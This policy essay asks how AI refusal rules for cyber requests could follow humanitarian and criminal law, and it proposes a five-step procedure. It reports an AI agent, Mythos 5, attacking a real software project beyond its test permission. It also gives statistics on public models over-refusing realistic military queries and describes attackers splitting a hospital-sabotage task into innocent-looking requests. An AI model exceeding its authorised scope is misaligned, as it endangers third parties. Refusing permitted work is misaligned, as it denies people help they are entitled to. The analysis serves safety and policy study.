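International humanitarian law (IHL) allows a soldier to disable an enemy's radar, and using malware to do it may harm fewer civilians than a bomb would. A refusal rule that copied IHL would therefore let a model help with some attacks. The model would need to distinguish a soldier with a lawful target from one with an unlawful target, and both from a criminal who claims to be a soldier. Providers avoid this problem in their public models by trying to block all three.

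### What a state must do first

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* has the reviewer first look for a specific ban. None exists for cyber tools. The reviewer then applies the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature, considering how the army expects to use the weapon.

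Lawyers disagree about whether this duty also binds states outside the Protocol, and about which programs count as weapons. CCDCOE would include at least every tool capable of an "attack" under IHL. A state that reviewed only those tools and read "attack" narrowly could skip malware that wipes records without causing physical damage. Costa Rica, by contrast, expects states to review ransomware.

Some of the review depends on the program's design. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10* concerns malware that would disable enemy military equipment but also temporarily impair the civilian systems it spreads through. Someone who reads the code can see that the malware spreads by itself and what triggers its harmful part, which is much of what they need to decide whether it is indiscriminate by nature.

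The rest depends on the operation. The United States reviews each new weapon and then each operation that uses one. Germany observes that cyber tools usually exploit weaknesses specific to one target, so developing the tool often coincides with planning the operation. A coding assistant may therefore be helping at a stage when the army is already making its targeting decisions, but it sees very little of what those decisions depend on:

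| Step | What the army needs | What the assistant might see |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the weapon | The finished program and its expected use | Part of the code |
| Verifying the target | Intelligence about what the system does and who uses it | A network address or software version |
| Weighing civilian harm | Knowledge of who relies on the system, and the expected military gain | Usually nothing |
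| Approving the operation | Orders and legal advice | The user's word |

A soldier who wanted to prove that an attack was lawful would often have to paste classified intelligence into the chat.

### Volunteers and the ICRC's rules

Volunteers who hack for one side may have no legal adviser. The IT Army of Ukraine assembled on Telegram early in the war with Russia, according to Vumetric's *Red Cross lays down hacktivism law as Ukraine war rages on* (2023). The ICRC (2023) quotes a pro-Ukrainian group that aimed to help win the war by "crippling aggressor economies" and blocking financial and government services. Other hackers reportedly disrupted hospital websites in Ukraine and allied countries. Some groups had thousands of hackers in their channels and gave members automated tools, so many attackers could use one person's code.

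International humanitarian law doesn't forbid civilians to hack military targets, but those who do may lose their protection from attack by participating directly in hostilities. They also lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. A civilian volunteer who disables an enemy radar can therefore go to prison for hacking even if the operation complied with every targeting rule.

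In October 2023, the ICRC published eight rules as a minimum for anyone who conducts cyber operations in an armed conflict. In short, they are:

1. Do not attack civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects alike.
3. When attacking a military objective, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
4. Do not conduct any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
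5. Do not attack things the population needs to survive, such as drinking water systems, or things that can release dangerous forces, such as dams.
6. Do not threaten violence to terrorise civilians.
7. Do not incite others to violate IHL.
8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

Rules 1, 3 and 5 concern cyber "attacks", a term the ICRC defines here to include disabling an object but not merely gaining access to information. Rule 4 covers any operation, so a volunteer who follows it does not have to decide whether locking an appointment system for a morning counts as an attack. Rule 4 is simpler and stricter than the Tallinn commentary, which allows an army to search a hospital's network for signs of military misuse.

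Rule 7 is the most relevant to a coding assistant, because the ICRC applies it to enabling attacks on civilian institutions as well as encouraging them. Its example is sharing technical details in a channel to help others carry out such attacks. The rule is written for people, but a model that explained to a volunteer how to break into a particular bank would be giving the same kind of help.

A state is responsible for violations by hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and it must not encourage violations by anyone else. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) advise states to keep civilians away from hostilities where feasible. States that use civilians anyway should bring them into the armed forces, or at least tell them about the risks and their obligations. Enlistment would also make it easier for a provider to check who a user is, because the army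 could confirm it, while a volunteer from a Telegram channel may have no proof.

### How often public models refuse soldiers

Soldiers without access to a specially adapted model have to use a public one, and public models refuse many military questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 queries written by US Army veterans. The veterans considered the queries realistic and common, but a model might classify them as unsafe.

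Among the public models, outright refusals ranged from 25.8% to 98.2%. Deflections, in which a model changed the subject or gave only a generic reply, ranged from 0% to 21.3%. Some of the results were:

| Public model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
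| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model received the same queries, so differences in the law cannot explain why refusal rates varied. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the queries with its reasoning mode off and 83.3% with it on. Training on military material did not necessarily reduce refusals. EdgeRunner 20B, one of the military models, refused 96.7%, almost the same share as the public model it was based on.

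These figures don't measure how often models refuse everyday military questions, because the researchers wanted queries that were likely to be refused. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and has a commercial interest in the result. The models they tested are at least a year old. The queries cover military work in general, so the refusal rate for lawful cyber operations could be higher or lower.

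### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also negotiate for a model with fewer restrictions. Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the military used the models.

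In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on the two prohibitions, so the two sides were not arguing about whether Claude could help disable an enemy radar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

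On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

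Two courts reached different results:

- On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misused the procurement law behind the designation. The court also said that the department was free to choose another supplier.
- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that a supplier who openly states its restrictions and enforces them is not the kind of risk the law was written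 for.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree. By early December there was no news of a decision, and both rulings stood.

Under these rulings, a provider can refuse the government's terms, and the government can buy from someone else. The courts disagree about how far the government may go to shut out a provider that refuses. Because the government used the designation instead of the Defense Production Act, neither ruling settles whether it could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without limits.

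### When a provider's data centre becomes a target

A provider that works for an army may put its own buildings at risk. Rodenhäuser and colleagues apply the usual test for a military objective to technology companies. Under that test, a company's infrastructure can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it.

A data centre that runs a model choosing targets for an army could easily meet that test. One that a soldier used last month to write a single piece of malware probably would not, since destroying the centre now would not take the malware away from the army. If the army's programmers used the centre every day, it would be more like an arms factory, a comparison The Intercept (2026) also makes.

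On 1 March 2026, drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. According to Abuwasel's *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the centres supported US military and intelligence networks.

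The public evidence for that justification is thin. The Intercept found it unclear whether the centres had any military use. Researchers at Just Security, quoted by Georgia Tech, pointed out that the US normally requires cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on US bases, and they knew of no special authorisation to move it to the Gulf. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the strikes likely war crimes. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that commercial centres supporting military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances. The two views are compatible, because commercial data centres can sometimes be lawful targets even if these were not.

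Even if the centres were military objectives, Iran had to weigh the expected harm to civilians. According to Georgia Tech, the strikes in the Emirates widely disrupted local banking. To reduce such harm, Rodenhäuser and colleagues advise companies to separate the systems that armies use from those that serve civilians, as far as feasible. Separation protects the bank's customers but gives the enemy a clearer military target.

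### Who should set the limits?

The main argument for deferring to a state is that elected officials answer to voters for how a country fights, while a software provider does not. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in the appeals case, says a company should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An army also has intelligence and legal advice that a provider lacks. Refusing can also lead to more destruction, since a commander who can't get a model's help to disable a radar may bomb the radar instead.

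But in practice "lawful" means lawful according to the customer's own lawyers. A government that takes the restrictive reading could conclude that its army may delete a civilian pension database, and a provider that has agreed to "all lawful uses" accepts that conclusion. A provider that sells to several governments may have to allow one army to do what another army's lawyers would forbid.

A provider's best argument for keeping its own limits is that it knows how its models fail, and may know long before an army that uses them. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 had permission to attack a simulated network but also attacked a real software project. If an army released a similar agent into an enemy's network, the agent could attack civilian systems too.

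The reliability argument can also favour the government. At the appeals hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that unexpectedly stops halfway through a lawful operation could endanger soldiers and civilians. Limits a provider states before the sale are easier to defend, because the army can plan around them or choose another supplier. Amodei made a similar distinction when he accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

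A provider therefore has the strongest case for deferring to a state when it has a contract with an identified government whose lawyers review each operation. The case is much weaker in a public chat, where a user who claims to act for a state may be a volunteer or a thief.

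## How could a refusal rule follow the legal thresholds?

In a public chat, a provider can't rely on a user's claim to be a soldier, a hospital technician or a hired tester, so its refusal rule has to give sensible results even if the claim is false. One published proposal, Irregular's framework, rates the technical content of a request and doesn't consider the law. Another, "Law-following AI", starts from the law, which causes problems where lawyers disagree.

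### Rating the content of a request

Linder and colleagues rate each request on five properties:

| Property | What the experts rate | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the work of an attack the model would do | Almost none; nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user meant harm | Negligible; critical to catastrophic |
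| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would show | A novice's; that of someone with about ten years' experience or more |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such a request | Almost never; routinely |

Security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and rated their properties without regard to the user's stated purpose. When two requests had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, the researchers revised the properties. They stopped when they could find no obvious counterexample.

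The contribution rating depends on how much work would remain for an attacker. A model that checks a private program for unused code contributes almost nothing to an attack. Searching the program for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing code to exploit them contributes much more. An agent that also finds vulnerable computers online and runs the exploit against them has done nearly all the work.

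The ratings can distinguish between requests that look alike. For example, two of the requests are for help making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on network equipment. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put them in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the network request as riskier and more complex, and think legitimate users would make it less often.

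They also judge harm one response at a time, because they expect a small number of capable attackers to cause most of the damage. But they add up defensive value across all users, so refusing a common request loses more of that value than refusing a rare one.

A provider still has to decide which ratings lead to a refusal. Under the strictest of three sample policies, a model helps only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest safer ones, which both looser policies would allow. Linder and colleagues recommend none of the three, and warn that the strictest would block a lot of legitimate work.

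These ratings do not depend on disputed questions of law. For a request to wipe a pension database, the experts would consider the financial harm, the scale of the disruption and how hard it would be to restore the records. They would not need to decide whether data legally counts as an object. If the agency had no backup, they would probably rate the risk as high, a category that includes major losses with some permanent effects.

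But the framework has a large gap. None of its five properties covers whether the user has permission, so an intruder and a tester working for the owner get the same ratings for the same request. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the framework with tiers of access for verified users, which the main providers now offer. They also have no automatic way to produce the ratings. Their experts disagreed about how much expertise some requests involved, and the researchers call the frequency ratings highly subjective.

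### Designing a model to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should serve their users only within the law. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order even if obeying would benefit the user. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its user too much. In one of their scenarios, a president orders a team of military AI agents specialising in cyber operations to assassinate an election opponent. Henchmen would start planning the killing, while law-following agents would refuse.

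They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they give core criminal and constitutional law priority over minor regulations. They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, which it does not do now. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes an option that needs no change in the law, in which developers could design a system to follow the rules that would bind a human who did the same thing. A coding assistant would then decline to write a program if writing it would be a crime for a human programmer. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", so a provider could still refuse lawful requests for other reasons.

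One argument for building on law instead of ethics is that law has established ways to resolve disputes. O'Keefe and colleagues make this argument mainly about American law, where courts can give an authoritative answer. The argument is much weaker for international humanitarian law (IHL), where governments disagree and none of them can bind the others.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways for an agent to decide when the law is unclear. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but it might then reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. Or it could predict what a court would decide, which they acknowledge works poorly for rules that seldom reach a court. For example, it is disputed whether data alone is an object, and even the ICC prosecutor takes no position, so an agent would have little to base a prediction on.

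*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to agreements between states. States would choose a treaty text, and the AI agents they deploy would refuse to violate it. The agents could interpret the text under the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the treaty could set its own rules of interpretation and create a body to settle disputes. States that wanted to protect pension records could write that protection into a new agreement. But the proposal focuses on new agreements about AI and agents deployed by states, so it offers little help to a company whose public assistant has to deal with a treaty from 1977.

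It also raises the possibility that agents will reach different answers from different language versions of a treaty. The French and English words for "object" in the First Additional Protocol already create this problem.

Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent runs into problems whether it follows the letter or the spirit of the law. If it follows the letter, it may look for the nearest harmful act that the wording permits. Under a rule against physical damage, for example, it might delete records and leave servers intact. If it follows the spirit, it has to judge what the rule is for, which brings back the disputes about values that following the law was supposed to avoid. The disagreement about data is partly such a dispute, because the case for protecting records relies heavily on the law's purpose.

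Telling a model to "follow international humanitarian law" would leave the interpretation to the model, which might not read the law the same way each time. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes such inconsistency both to vague rules and to well-written rules that a system interprets differently in different contexts. A provider can at least address the vagueness by deciding in advance how its model should treat disputed law.

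### Three ways to handle disputed law

A provider could build its rule on the restrictive reading, which counts only injury or physical damage. The rule would be fairly easy to apply, and few governments could accuse the provider of overstating the law. But a rule that covered only attacks in this sense would let the model help wipe a whole country's pension records, as long as the servers weren't physically damaged and nobody was likely to get hurt.

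The expansive reading would protect the records, but the provider would have to choose among several versions of it, such as France's and Costa Rica's. A model that refused to help with any attack would be stricter than the expansive reading, since some attacks are lawful.

The provider could also ignore the labels and base the model's refusals only on foreseeable effects, such as whether pensioners would go unpaid, how long a district would be without power, and whether anyone could die. Both readings already count indirect deaths and injuries, so they seldom conflict with this approach in the worst cases. The provider would still have to decide how much disruption is too much when nobody is likely to get hurt, because the treaties give no figure.

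For a public assistant, the best of these options is to decide based on predicted effects. The assistant seldom has the facts to apply the targeting rules, and a prediction about missed pension payments is easier to check than a claim about the meaning of "object".

This approach produces refusals closer to the expansive reading, because an army whose lawyers accept the restrictive reading would still get no help with wiping the pension records. A critic could say that the provider has taken sides in a dispute that governments should settle. But the provider can refuse an operation without calling it illegal, and providers already refuse plenty of lawful work. The model can explain that it won't help because people would stop receiving their pensions. If the user asks about the law, it should describe both readings.

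Keeping legal conclusions out of the rule also limits the provider's influence over the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could alter how every law-following agent behaves by changing one interpretation. A provider that trained one reading of IHL into a model with millions of users would have similar power, and nobody could appeal its decision.

Caution can also cause harm. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that an autonomous weapon with permissive targeting rules could harm civilians, while an overcautious one could refuse a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who rely on it. Soldiers are less likely to depend on a public coding assistant during a battle, so a provider can make it more cautious than a system it has adapted for an army.

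### A procedure in five steps

The procedure below draws on the two proposals and the law, but none of these sources contains it in this form. The provider would build it into the model's training, its classifiers and its checks on users.

| Step | What to establish | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorisation | Whether someone entitled to do so has permitted this act on this system | "Without right" and the exception for authorised testing in the Budapest Convention; national hacking laws |
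| 2. Function | What the target does for people, starting with medical care | The duty to respect and protect medical units; the protection of drinking water and other essentials; heavier penalties in British and American law |
| 3. Effects | What harm is foreseeable, both directly and through other systems that depend on the target | The "reasonably expected" test for an attack; the civilian side of proportionality; "damage" in the American hacking statute |
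| 4. Output | How close the output is to a finished tool, and whether it fits a particular target | "Designed or adapted primarily" in the Budapest Convention; the Tallinn experts' view of malware written for a specific target |
| 5. Purpose | What the conversation shows about the intended use | The intent required for tool offences and for aiding and abetting; the British test of believing that criminal use is likely |

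Steps 2 to 5 determine how much evidence of permission the model needs:

- If the act is harmless or easy to reverse, the model can assume permission unless something suggests otherwise.
- If the act could seriously disrupt a service, or the output is a finished tool for breaking in, the provider must first have verified the user's organisation and its authority over the target.
- If the act would foreseeably endanger patients or cut people off from something they need to survive, the model refuses, whatever permission the user claims to have.

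A model in a chat cannot assess military advantage, and O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report cites the view that nobody can calculate it in the abstract. The procedure therefore uses only half of the proportionality test, the expected harm to civilians. That half can give the model a reason to refuse to help with an operation, but it can't establish that the operation is lawful.

### When the facts are missing

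A refusal rule based on legal thresholds is hard to apply because the model may not know who owns the target or what depends on it. Sometimes it can ask the user, and an agent working inside a company's systems can check much of this itself. In the remaining cases, the provider can consider whether the answer would still be acceptable if the user were lying about having permission. Linder and colleagues similarly rate offensive risk by assuming that the user means harm.

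Under this test, the model would help with most ordinary programming, because someone who is lying gains little from help with a crashed spreadsheet. It would refuse a request for a finished exploit against a named company's server until the provider has verified the user. If the target is unknown, as with a script that opens the breakers at a substation, the model should base its decision on what substations usually supply, rather than assume that this one is disconnected.

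Some honest defenders will be unable to get the help they need. Linder and colleagues note that a model can give a partial answer when a full one would be too risky. It could help an unverified technician at a clinic plan a security test, understand the results and fix the flaws, but not write the exploit. That still leaves a real burden on small organisations. A clinic with no security team may not be able to wait two weeks for Anthropic's approval, and an independent tester cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access.

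An enemy in wartime never consents to an attack, so a public model that followed the procedure would refuse to help even with lawful ones. A provider that wants to support lawful attacks would need a separate contract with a government.

Criminal law sets the minimum standard in this procedure. If IHL set it instead, the procedure would permit most peacetime crime, since stealing data is not an attack on either reading. A request to copy a company's records without permission therefore fails at step 1, even if nothing would stop working. IHL then adds stricter conditions for the systems people most depend on.

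Criminal law can also be too strict a standard. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report warns that automatic compliance with the law could revive seldom-enforced rules in situations lawmakers never meant them to cover. A model shouldn't refuse to explain a login error just because the user may have broken a website's terms of service. The minimum should therefore come from serious offences that most countries share, such as breaking into computers and destroying data.

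Relying on shared offences also makes it less important which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law of the place where the developer, servers, user or affected people are located. But British law is stricter than German law on dual-use tools. A provider that wants one rule for both countries can have its model supply such a tool unless the conversation suggests that this user will probably commit a crime with it.

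### Medical systems first

Medical care comes before other functions because the duty to respect it doesn't depend on the disputes about functionality and data. That duty doesn't apply in peacetime, but the danger to patients is the same.

The model should consider how the act would affect patient care. A filter that blocked any request containing the word "hospital" would stop the technicians who keep hospitals running, and would miss an attack on a blood-testing company with no medical term in its name. The model should also judge acts against other essentials, such as drinking water, by their effects.

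### Finished tools and general explanations

The closer an answer comes to a finished tool for a particular target, the stronger the case for refusing it unless the user proves they have permission. Both bodies of law give this some support. The Tallinn experts treated malware designed for a specific target differently from malware posted openly, and the Budapest Convention's tool offence depends on what a program is mainly for.

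A program without a particular target can be as dangerous as one with a target. Malware that spreads by itself may hit both hospitals and military bases, and international humanitarian law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A model should refuse to write such malware even if the user names no victim.

Building such limits into a model may seem unusual under IHL, which mostly regulates how armies use weapons rather than how engineers design them. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report cites the International Court of Justice's treatment of nuclear weapons, whose legality depended mainly on the circumstances of their use. The report suggests that limits on design fit best where limits on use can't ensure compliance. A public coding assistant is a good example, because the provider can't control what happens to a program once the user has copied it.

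### Advising and executing

In Linder and colleagues' framework, a model that explains how to do something can receive the same ratings as an agent that does it. They suggest adding this distinction as another property, since an organisation may want to permit advice but prohibit execution.

A person who only writes malware may still be guilty of helping, so the distinction between writing it and running it matters less in law than it first seems to. If a model provides a finished program that needs only one command to start, the user has very little left to do, whereas a general explanation of how ransomware works leaves most of the work to the user.

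Execution needs extra checks. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a law-following agent refuse to use illegal means or follow illegal orders. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during a lawful exercise shows why this matters. An agent should therefore repeat step 1 whenever it reaches a new system, and stop if the permission does not cover that system. It should also ask a person before doing anything it can't undo.

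A refusal rule cannot rely on the model's judgement alone, because Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it could recognise the harm. The provider also needs controls outside the model, such as a filter on its actions and network access limited to approved targets. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI system should need the equivalent of any legal approval a person would need to use a tool.

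### What a user's words can prove

Purpose matters a great deal in criminal law, but Linder and colleagues recommend ignoring what users say about it. The two approaches are easier to reconcile if the model treats admissions and excuses differently. If a user says the program is for getting revenge on a former employer, the model should take that as true and refuse. A claim that the program is for an authorised test should not lift any of the restrictions in step 4, because anyone can make that claim.

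Even an admission should be interpreted carefully, because novelists and security trainers also write about crimes. A request for a scene in which a hacker attacks a bank reveals no criminal purpose, and the scene does not need working code.

The model should rely on what the user says about the task and ignore clues about what kind of person the user is. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report describes how a model could learn that men commit more violent crime than women and start refusing men's requests more often. In a war, a model could make the same mistake based on a user's language or nationality.

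The model's own legal reasoning also needs limits. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a system with enough legal skill could justify its actions so cleverly that people would not notice the flaws. An agent may use legal reasoning to decide to stop, but it should not be able to use it to justify acting without a required permission.

### Requests that add up

Attackers can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Linder and colleagues therefore describe their framework as necessary but not sufficient, and say that providers also need controls that evaluate many requests together.

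One of their examples concerns a hospital's backup power. A user asks an agent to apply a new scheme for deciding which equipment gets power first, then to set up a recommended schedule for testing the generators. Both requests are ordinary maintenance. The user then asks the agent to delay the switch to emergency power unless the user's own staff account is still active. The researchers give the sequence their highest risk rating because people could die.

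The request for a delay is dangerous on its own, because there is no good reason for patients' electricity to depend on one employee's account. A competent filter should catch it without seeing the other two requests. The example would be a harder test if the user had disguised the delay as another routine setting. The agent could then check whether power would still reach the wards on time in an outage with all the changes in place. If it couldn't tell, it should leave the system alone and ask the hospital's engineers.

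The model should apply the five steps to everything it has built so far in a project, as well as to the latest message. Anthropic already supplements its classifiers by monitoring conversations after they end. But a patient attacker can spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models, and no single provider will see all of it. Closer monitoring also means staff read more private conversations.

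### Five requests

The table applies the procedure to five requests. The columns for the two readings cover wartime, and the criminal law column covers peacetime unless otherwise noted.

| Request | Restrictive reading | Expansive reading | Criminal law | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a hospital's files to lock staff out | Unlawful interference with medical work; also an attack if injury or death is foreseeable | Unlawful interference and an attack | A crime without permission | Refuse |
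| Back up a hospital's own records | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if the hospital permits it | Help, but check any copy that would leave the hospital's control |
| Wipe a civilian pension database during a war | Not an attack if nobody expects physical harm, though other rules may forbid it | Unlawful attack on a civilian object | A crime without permission, but soldiers generally have immunity for lawful acts of war | Refuse |
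| Test a clinic's network with the clinic's permission | Not restricted | Not restricted | Lawful within the limits of the permission | Help a verified tester fully; help others with planning and repairs |
| Change a hospital's backup power in three requests | Maintenance is lawful; the delay is unlawful interference, and an attack if deaths are foreseeable | Maintenance is lawful; the delay is unlawful interference and an attack | Maintenance is lawful with permission; sabotage is a crime | Help with the maintenance if nothing looks wrong; refuse the delay and review the earlier changes |

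The two readings clearly disagree about legality only for the pension database. These are chosen examples, so they can't show how often the disagreement would matter in practice. But they suggest that a provider can decide many requests without resolving the legal dispute.

Hospitals encrypt records so that a thief who steals a laptop cannot read them, and a model should help with that. The request in the table counts as sabotage because its aim is to lock staff out of the files. If a hospital wants to rehearse for a ransomware attack, the model can help write the exercise and plan how the wards would run on paper records, without producing any malware.

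Backing up records is harder to judge from the commands alone, because a thief would also copy everything. Anthropic classes cloud administration and disaster planning as benign, but prohibits moving stolen data out of its owner's control, including through a well-known cloud service. The destination and the permission therefore matter more than the copying. A transfer to storage that the hospital rents is routine. If the user wants the records in a personal account and asks how to hide the transfer from the hospital, the model should refuse.

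The procedure departs furthest from the restrictive reading in the pension database case. A soldier could truthfully say that their government's lawyers had approved the operation. The public model would still refuse, because it cannot check the claim and the people who depend on the payments would suffer whether or not the claim was true.

In the clinic test, a tester may overlook the limits of the clinic's permission. The clinic can agree to a test of its own computers, but its patients have not agreed to be put in danger, so the tester should keep away from equipment that is treating someone. The clinic also cannot give permission to test servers that belong to its software supplier. If the agent finds a way from the clinic's network into the supplier's, it should report the flaw and go no further until the supplier also agrees to a test.
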